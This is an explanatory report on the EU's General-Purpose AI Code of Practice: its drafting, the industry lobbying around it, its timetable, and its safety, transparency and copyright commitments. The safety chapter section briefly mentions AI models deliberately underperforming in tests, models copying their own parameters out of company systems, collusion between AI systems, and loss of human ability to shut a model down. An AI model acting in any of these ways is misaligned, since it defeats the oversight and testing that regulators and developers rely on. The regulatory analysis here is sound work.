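# The European Commission's presentation of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025

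## The presentation of 10 July 2025 and what officials said

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), published the final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. By signing and following the Code, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

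Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover every provider, which the AI Act defines as a company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The safety and security chapter covers only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Code came out almost ten weeks late, while European companies were campaigning to postpone the Act.

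### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI came first, in February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models were next. Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of such a model four duties:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and hand this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
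- Give downstream providers, meaning companies that build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover rights reservations, the statements (often machine-readable) by which copyright holders refuse text and data mining of their works.
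- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they make the model's weights, architecture and usage information public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and large enough to have a significant impact on the EU market, for instance through harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. Examples in the European Commission's full press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities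 or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps).

A provider can contest this legal presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), guidelines that the Commission issued later in July 2025 let a provider argue that, despite its training compute, a model's capabilities show it presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, and the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists it as under review.

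Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents, such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach that the model directly or indirectly led to, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

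Articles 53 and 55 do not specify how much testing is enough or what a copyright policy must contain. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that cover at least the duties in those articles. A provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that meets the standard will enjoy a presumption of conformity, which the Act does not attach to a code. Signing the code is optional, but a provider that uses neither the code nor a standard must still meet the duties, show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and have the Commission assess them.

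Article 56 also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the authorities found the code inadequate. Companies that disliked the Code therefore could not assume they would avoid common rules if it failed.

### Drafting and delay

The AI Office opened the process in July 2024 and held an online kick-off plenary on 30 September. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees. The AI Office appointed the 13 experts as Chairs and Vice-Chairs of four working groups, and they presented a first draft on 14 November 2024. The plan then was to finish four drafting rounds by April 2025, according to the Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

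The Code went through three drafts before the final text. The third, released in March, had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The published Code has 12. The European Commission's press release cited input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, but its question-and-answer page on the Code, last updated in July 2026, lists over 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

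The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 for a finished code. By then they were under pressure from several sides. Kroet reported in *EU Commission to stage workshop*, for Euronews, that Meta's global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said in February that the company would not sign, and that the US government's mission to the EU had written in April to argue that the Code stifled innovation. Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked the Commission to keep the text "as simple as possible". Publishers and other rights-holders also objected that the rules broke EU copyright law.

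Others feared that the lobbying was working. On 25 June more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking her not to dilute the Code. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they wanted mandatory outside testing of models with systemic risk, a procedure for emergency amendments, and a safety unit of 100 staff inside the AI Office. They also pointed out that most obligations would fall on between five and fifteen companies.

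The Commission held a final workshop in Brussels on 2 and 3 July, with the "benefits of signing the Code" on the agenda. *AI Act* (Szczepanski, 2025) reported that nearly a thousand people attended the closing plenary on 3 July. The Commission had still not published the Code or the guidelines that were to accompany it.

### The campaign to stop the clock

Also on 3 July, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies published an open letter to von der Leyen. The companies included ASML, Philips and the French model developer Mistral (Kroet 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*), as well as Airbus and Mercedes-Benz. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, covering both the rules on general-purpose models due that August and the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, then due in August 2026 (RCR Wireless, *Major European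 enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*). The companies argued that they needed the time to implement the rules and that the EU needed it to simplify them.

Some governments were sympathetic. Out-Law reported that the Polish government had drafted proposals that included a legislative pause like the one the EU had already used for its sustainability reporting rules.

Kroet (2025) reports in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* that Google's representatives asked about grace periods at a meeting on 27 June with a member of the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They asked because the Code and guidelines would appear "only days ahead of their applicability". That is a fair point about the Code but a weaker one about the Act, because providers had been able to read the duties in Articles 53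 and 55 since 2024, though they lacked the Commission's view of how to fulfil them.

The Commission answered at its regular midday briefing on Friday 4 July. A Bloomberg reporter asked when it would decide whether to stop the clock. According to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He explained that Parliament and the member states had written the deadlines into law, and the Commission's job was to enforce them.

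Regnier added that, within those legal limits, the Commission would do what it could for industry. He mentioned a planned package to simplify digital rules, a help desk for companies, and the timing of the Code, for which the end of the year was under consideration. When the reporter asked what "implementation" of a voluntary code meant, Regnier said the date by which signatories would commit to it "can be discussed". Another journalist brought up an interview in which Virkkunen had apparently promised a decision within a month on stopping the clock, depending on the state of the technical standards for high-risk systems. Regnier gave no date and said the standards would be ready when they were ready.

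The deadline for general-purpose models held. Regnier had listed the deadline for high-risk systems alongside it as equally fixed, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed Article 113 of the Act, which now gives 2 December 2027 for a large group of those systems.

### What the Commission announced

The Commission released the Code on Thursday 10 July with a press notice and a statement from Virkkunen. AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025) quoted her as calling publication "an important step" towards making the most advanced models available in Europe safe and transparent as well as innovative. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. She invited all providers of general-purpose models to sign, saying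 this would secure "a clear, collaborative route to compliance".

The European Commission's notice *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) offers signatories "a reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways. According to the question-and-answer page, the AI Office would concentrate on checking whether a signatory keeps to the Code, while any other provider would have to make its own case for compliance. These benefits are procedural, and they neither exempt signatories from any duty nor guarantee that a company which follows the Code has obeyed the law.

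The press notice did not mention that signatories would also be treated leniently in the first year. On 1 July Bertuzzi (2025) had reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had promised signatories a grace period "due to delays and technical challenges" in a presentation to member states. Three days later Regnier told reporters there was none. Yet the question-and-answer page describes something very close to one. If a signatory does not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith during the first year and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The European Commission's separate guidance on signing is more guarded, stating that the AI Office will "not necessarily" regard such a company as having broken its commitments.

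This is consistent with a strict reading of Regnier's words, in which the legal duties began on time for everybody and the AI Office would be lenient only in how it responded to a shortfall. MLex, however, wrote later in July that the Commission had "finally acknowledged" a grace period that it had first denied. The MLex reading seems closer to how a company would have seen it, because a regulator's commitment to overlook an incomplete effort for a year is valuable whatever it is called, and only signatories received it.

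### The timetable

On 10 July, the Commission said the duties would apply from 2 August 2025. The AI Office would be able to enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market.

The one-year gap comes from Article 113 of the Act, which applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but delays Article 101, the provision on fines, until 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €35 million or 7% mentioned in AP's story that day is a ceiling for other breaches of the Act. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code, which gives providers another small reason to sign.

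A provider that released a model in September 2025 needed documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary from the day of release. If the model had systemic risk, the provider also had to notify the AI Office without delay, but no fine was possible before August 2026. A provider that had released a model in June 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

### What was still missing on the day

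The promises to signatories depended on an endorsement that the Code had not yet received, so a signature had no settled legal value at the time. The press notice says that providers will be able to demonstrate compliance through the Code "once the Code is endorsed by the Member States and the Commission". Endorsement required an assessment of whether the Code adequately covered the duties in the Act. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) noted that the Commission expected this assessment "in the coming weeks".

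The Commission had not yet published its guidelines either. They were to define when a model counts as general-purpose, when it has systemic risk, and who its provider is. The last definition matters to any company that modifies somebody else's model. On 10 July, a business in a borderline case might not be able to tell from the Code alone whether it applied to them.

There was also no list of signatories. Kroet (2025), in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, wrote that it was unclear how many companies would sign, or whether they could sign only some chapters. A source told her that signatories would not have to comply fully by 2 August.

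Industry groups complained about the lack of time. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, said that companies were "left in the dark" and needed a fair period in which to comply. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, joined fellow member Axel Voss and others in a letter alleging that the Commission had allowed late cuts to provisions on public transparency and a weakening of those on risk. They asked why it had not consulted Parliament on changes of that size when most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft. If that report was right, some stakeholders saw much more of the last stage than others, which fits poorly with Virkkunen's description of the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". Benifei still wanted the Code to work, and argued that after such concessions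 the companies had "no excuse not to uphold" it.

The Commission issued the guidelines in July and invited providers on 17 July to sign the Code. On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, declared the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

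## What the safety and security chapter requires

The safety and security chapter contains 10 of the Code's 12 commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. Neither the AI Act nor the chapter sets a maximum level of risk. Each signatory writes its own standard for acceptable risk, justifies it to the AI Office, and must follow it when developing and releasing models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a web edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, which includes a statement by the experts who drafted it.

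### Writing a Framework and identifying risks

Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks. Among other things, the Framework has to set out:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of training
- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it needs at each level of risk
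- when the company expects to have a model that passes the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far
- who in the company is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed with a model

The company must review the Framework at least once a year after launching a model, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why.

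Commitment 2 covers the identification of risks. A signatory always has to consider four "specified" risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.
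- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The company has more discretion in this search, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most capable models. A company might conclude, for example, that discrimination falls outside the chapter because weaker models produce discriminatory output too.

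Companies have to consider a model's tendencies and surroundings as well as its abilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that these factors include adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, which are particular concerns with models that act on their own. For each risk they identify, companies then write scenarios of how the harm could occur.

### Analysing the risks

Commitment 3 requires the signatory to gather background information on each risk, test the model, work out how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The signatory must also continue monitoring after the model's release.

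The rules on testing are more demanding. Tests must be at least "state of the art" and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities, and must guard against a model deliberately underperforming. The chapter gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The rules' effectiveness depends on the tests available, and for some risks even the state of the art may not be very good. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has described safety benchmarks, including those for the four specified risks, as "still in development".

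A signatory also has to have qualified outsiders test the model. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one (explained below).
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

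After releasing a model, the company must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether to proceed

Commitment 4 requires the company to compare its findings with criteria it has already written down. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

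To take a made-up example, a company might place a model in its first cyber tier if it helps a beginner exploit known vulnerabilities, and in its second if it can break into well-defended systems unaided. The Framework would describe how to tell when a model has reached each tier and what safeguards it then needs. The company also has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve after testing, or users may get around the safeguards. A model that scores just below the second tier may therefore need that tier's safeguards.

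The company may proceed with development, internal use or release only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.

A signatory can loosen its criteria by updating its Framework, but it would be hard to do so without the regulator noticing. The chapter does not forbid an update that raises the level of acceptable risk, but the signatory would have to justify the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) sees the main benefit in fixing the criteria beforehand, but its reason, that a company then cannot loosen them when a commercially important launch approaches, seems a bit too strong.

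### Safety and security measures

Commitment 5 lets the company choose its safety measures, as long as the measures withstand attempts to defeat them. Examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to vetted users first.

Commitment 6, on security, aims to stop anyone from stealing the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, or getting unauthorised access to them. At a minimum, the company must plan for threats from insiders and from a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders can include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The company must plan for better-resourced attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, only if it expects them. An appendix lists measures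 such as encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the parameters. A company can use alternatives if they achieve the same objectives.

Models less capable than at least one freely downloadable model are exempt from Commitment 6. This makes sense, because someone who stole such a model would gain little that they could not download legally.

### Reporting and publication

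Commitment 7 requires the company to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The report also includes test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also update the report when something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a new ability or a serious incident.

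Commitments 8 and 9, discussed below, cover responsibility within the company and serious incidents. Commitment 10 requires the company to keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after launch. It must also publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET criticised this condition for limiting public scrutiny. The company can also leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Researchers, journalists and customers may therefore get very little, but the AI Office receives the Framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires.

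Several of these duties are lighter for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company has to compare the new model with a reference model that either went through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. It must then show that the new model:

- raises no materially different risk scenario
- scores no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences
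- has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk

If the model passes, the company can skip outside evaluation, free access for researchers, the six-monthly updates and the published summary of the Model Report. This mostly helps with smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, since a new flagship model would normally score higher than its predecessor. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have gone through the chapter's full assessment, which is a weakness, although the company must have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped.

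### A worked calendar

Suppose a signatory launches a model on Monday 1 March 2027 and discovers on 10 March that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Last day to approve the Framework, two weeks before launch |
| 22 February | AI Office must have the Framework, if the company approved it on 15 February |
| 1 March | Launch; Model Report due |
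| 15 March | First report on the breach, five days after discovery |
| 22 March | Full Model Report, if the company used the 15-business-day extension |
| 12 April | First update on the breach, if it is still unresolved and the first report went in on 15 March |
| 60 days after the breach is resolved | Final report on the breach |
| 1 September | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable and no exception applies |

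The Framework may be due earlier, because the company must also approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model has systemic risk. The company gets the extension to 22 March only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies, without delay, an interim report that includes its reasons for finding the risks acceptable. In this example, the AI Office could receive a report of a serious breach a week before the full Model Report. The chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a model before launch.

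For the first report on an incident, the limit depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights

These limits apply unless circumstances are exceptional, and they also cover incidents in which the company has good reason to suspect its model was involved. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident. The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, which can be well after the incident. If the company in the example had known about the breach on 10 March but connected it to the model only on 20 March, the first report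 would be due on 25 March. This gives companies some incentive not to investigate closely, although the chapter also requires them to follow media reports, incident databases and other sources. Near misses have no deadline of their own, but they can oblige a company to review its Framework or update its Model Report.

### The letter from members of Parliament

Andrews reported that five members of the European Parliament objected to the late changes on public transparency and risk: Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. They came from several political groups. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, wrote that they had sent the Commission their complaint as written questions by 9 July, the day before publication. Voss added that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act and created legal uncertainty.

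The final text supports them on publication. A company initially decides whether publishing a summary is "necessary", and can argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has all the information needed to manage the risk.

Their complaint about risk assessment is harder to judge. In March, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) objected in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that the third draft treated fundamental-rights risks as voluntary. They urged Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The final version requires companies to draw on fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but does not make these rights a specified risk. Benifei told Andrews that the members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The final chapter also has measurable tiers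 and compulsory safety margins, so much of the risk assessment survived.

Their objection that providers saw the final draft when Parliament did not concerns fairness more than legality, because the Act gives Parliament no vote on a code. Within a week, Benifei and McNamara endorsed the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they called on all providers to sign the Code and implement it in full.

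Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told reporters that the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the AI Act, although he conceded that the safety measures had become more streamlined.

### What the drafters asked for

The Chairs and Vice-Chairs responsible for the chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". They were judging their own work, but CSET also concluded that the chapter went far beyond current industry practice.

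They attached conditions to this praise. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, the same range as in the open letter of 25 June. They warned that within a few years hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold. They wanted the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and give companies a quick, reliable way to contest it. Otherwise, rules meant for a handful of large developers could apply to companies whose models are far from the frontier.

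The drafters also asked for:

- regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases
- the 100 safety staff that the June letter had also proposed, and 200 for implementing the AI Act as a whole, with better pay and faster hiring for technical experts
- a foresight unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI
- a dedicated channel for whistleblowers

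The AI Office's staffing matters more under this chapter than it would under a law with fixed limits. Companies have to use "state-of-the-art" methods throughout, and the Office can enforce that only if its staff know what those methods are.

### How company practice compares

Before the final text came out, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared companies' published documents with a draft of the safety measures. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is evidence that the industry had already thought of most of the measures. It does not show that the companies complied with them, and the paper does not claim that it does.

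*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) took a stricter approach, scoring the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

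Their criteria are not those of the Code, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company met 18% of its commitments. Still, several of the weakest areas are ones that the chapter covers:

| What Stelling and colleagues found | What the chapter requires |
|---|---|
| Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate | Written acceptance criteria, with measurable tiers for the four specified risks |
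| Companies mostly offered research plans as safeguards against loss of control | Appropriate safeguards before proceeding, if the risk is otherwise unacceptable |
| Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification | A changelog for every update |

The study covers what companies had put in writing, and their actual practices may be stronger or weaker. It is also a year old. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. Later that month, OpenAI published an account of how its safety and security work fits the Code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

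Such accounts are hard for outsiders to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few external assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists. The chapter's condition on publication does not help. Some researchers test the models directly instead. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an index that grades models on the four specified risks, with overall grades from B+ to F+. Such grades can show that a model behaves dangerously, but not whether its developer left a safety margin or would have stopped the launch.

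Even the AI Office, which sees much more, may struggle to compare companies. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. They also pay less consistent attention to special arrangements such as "trusted access" programmes, which can change how risky a model is.

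### Who is responsible within a company

Commitment 8 requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risk itself, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. Companies must also provide enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture", for instance by not retaliating against employees who report concerns to the authorities.

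The chapter describes one arrangement that normally satisfies the rule on responsibilities. A board committee oversees the process, executives such as the head of research manage the risks, and internal auditors check the work. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors everything and must not also run research or product development. Few companies had documented anything similar. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

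A company can choose a different arrangement if it is "suitable" for its structure, but the chapter gives little indication of what would be suitable. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a study of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). By then the Code had been out for more than 15 months, and the AI Office had been able to impose fines for almost three months. The study covers how to interpret the commitment and what companies should do first, drawing on the wording and purpose of the text and on practice in other safety-critical industries. It identifies the allocation of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification and includes a detailed checklist.

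## What the transparency and copyright chapters require

The Code's other two commitments cover documentation and copyright. The documentation goes to regulators and business customers, and the public may not see any of it. The copyright chapter gives outsiders some rights, including a way to complain.

### Documentation

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), whose drafting Oliver and Bommasani led, sets out three measures. Signatories must document each model by the time they place it on the EU market and keep the documentation up to date. They must provide the relevant parts to downstream providers and, on request, to the authorities. They must also check the documentation's quality, protect it from unintended changes and keep it as evidence of compliance.

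The *Model Documentation Form* lists everything the company has to record. Using the form itself is optional. Many of the answers are short, with a recommended 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on how the company trained it. Boxes next to each item show who can receive it:

| Subject | Downstream providers receive | Only the authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, release dates, any model it is based on | Proof of authenticity |
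| Design | Architecture, types of input and output, approximate size | Main design choices and the reasons for them, exact size |
| Use | Usage policy, intended uses, suitable systems, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Main stages, methods and the reasons for key choices |
| Data | Types, broad sources, how the company cleaned and processed it | How the company obtained it, amount, subject matter, checks for illegal content and bias |
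| Computing and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation, energy used |

The AI Office can get more precise figures than national authorities can. For example, it can see the amount of computation used in training to two significant figures, while a national authority sees only the order of magnitude. Both receive information only when the AI Office requests it, either for itself or for a national authority. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the task. The company must answer within the period set in the request.

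Downstream providers should receive the items meant for them without having to ask. They can also request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The company has 14 days to provide it, except in exceptional circumstances.

A company building a recruitment tool on another provider's model would learn the model's intended uses and the broad sources of its training data. It would not learn how the provider checked that data for bias, which is an important concern in recruitment. The company could ask for this information, but the provider might withhold some of it, citing trade secrets.

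The third draft's transparency section was stricter than the final text in some respects. It required companies to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model from the market, whereas the final text counts from the model's launch. For a model launched in 2026 and withdrawn in 2032, the final text would end the period in 2036 instead of 2042. The third draft also did not require downstream providers to ask for the further information. But it required companies to act only "in a timely manner", so the final text's 14-day limit is a gain for customers.

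### Where the open-source exemption ends

The transparency chapter does not apply to free and open-source models that meet the Act's conditions, unless they have systemic risk. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Letting anyone download the model is therefore not enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, models that the provider monetises do not qualify either, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains.

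The exemption for open-source models covers only documentation. Their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Under the transparency chapter, it then has to document only the modification.

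### One news site and the five copyright measures

EU copyright law normally requires permission to copy a work. A 2019 directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material, if a company has lawful access to the work and the copyright holder has not reserved the right to mine it. The copyright chapter describes how a company can show that it has a policy for complying with these rules. Following the chapter does not prove that the company has complied with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

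Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the Vice-Chairs, contains the copyright chapter's five measures. A news publisher with some free articles and some behind a paywall can illustrate what they do. AI companies use crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages in bulk. The publisher bars these crawlers from its whole site through its robots.txt file, which specifies the pages automated visitors may fetch.

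Measure 1.1 requires a company that signs the code to put its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make people in the company responsible for it. The chapter only encourages the company to make a summary public, so a publisher may never see the policy.

Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, a signatory's crawlers must not get around paywalls. They must also avoid websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. If a notorious pirate site has copied paywalled articles, this rule may keep those copies out of the training data, but it does not cover copies on a small blog that no authority has examined.

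The free articles depend on Measure 1.3, which requires the signatory's crawlers to obey robots.txt. Signatories must also obey other machine-readable rights reservations, such as metadata attached to a particular photograph or article, if:

- an international or European standards body has adopted the method, or
- the method is state of the art, copyright holders widely use it, and there is general agreement on it after discussions organised at EU level.

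The signatory must publish information about its crawlers and how they handle rights reservations, and offer automatic notice of changes. Publishers can use this information to find a crawler's name, which they need to block it by name. If the signatory also runs a search engine, the chapter encourages, but does not require, it to ensure that blocking the AI crawler does not directly harm the site's indexing in search results.

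A robots.txt file covers only the publisher's own site, so it does not protect an article that a partner has republished elsewhere. The Code's robots.txt measure applies only to crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. A signatory that obtains a ready-made dataset from someone who ignored the file has not broken this commitment, although it may have broken copyright law.

Measure 1.4 requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards to stop their models from reproducing training content in ways that infringe copyright. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about them in the documentation. A publisher can therefore expect some protection against a chatbot reproducing its articles, but not a guarantee.

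Measure 1.5 requires signatories to give copyright holders an electronic contact point and a way to complain about breaches of the signatory's copyright commitments. Signatories must handle each complaint with care and without unreasonable delay, but they can disregard complaints that clearly have no basis and repeats of a complaint they have already answered for the same copyright holder. The chapter sets no specific deadline and does not provide for outside review of the signatory's answers.

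None of the five measures entitles the publisher to payment, a list of the articles used, or the removal of its articles from a model already trained on them. The publisher would have to negotiate or go to court for those, and the Code leaves its legal rights intact.

### What changed after the third draft

The third draft's copyright section was softer than the final chapter on several points, but it included a check on third-party data that the final text drops. A company using protected works that someone else had collected without permission had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers involved had obeyed robots.txt. The Chair said that all categories of stakeholders had criticised this proposal, according to *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights.

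This is the most serious softening because it removes even a modest incentive to ask where data came from. Open Future had already complained in March, in *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025), that the commitments dealt mostly with web crawling. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry likewise thought the final section lacked safeguards against the misuse of third-party data.

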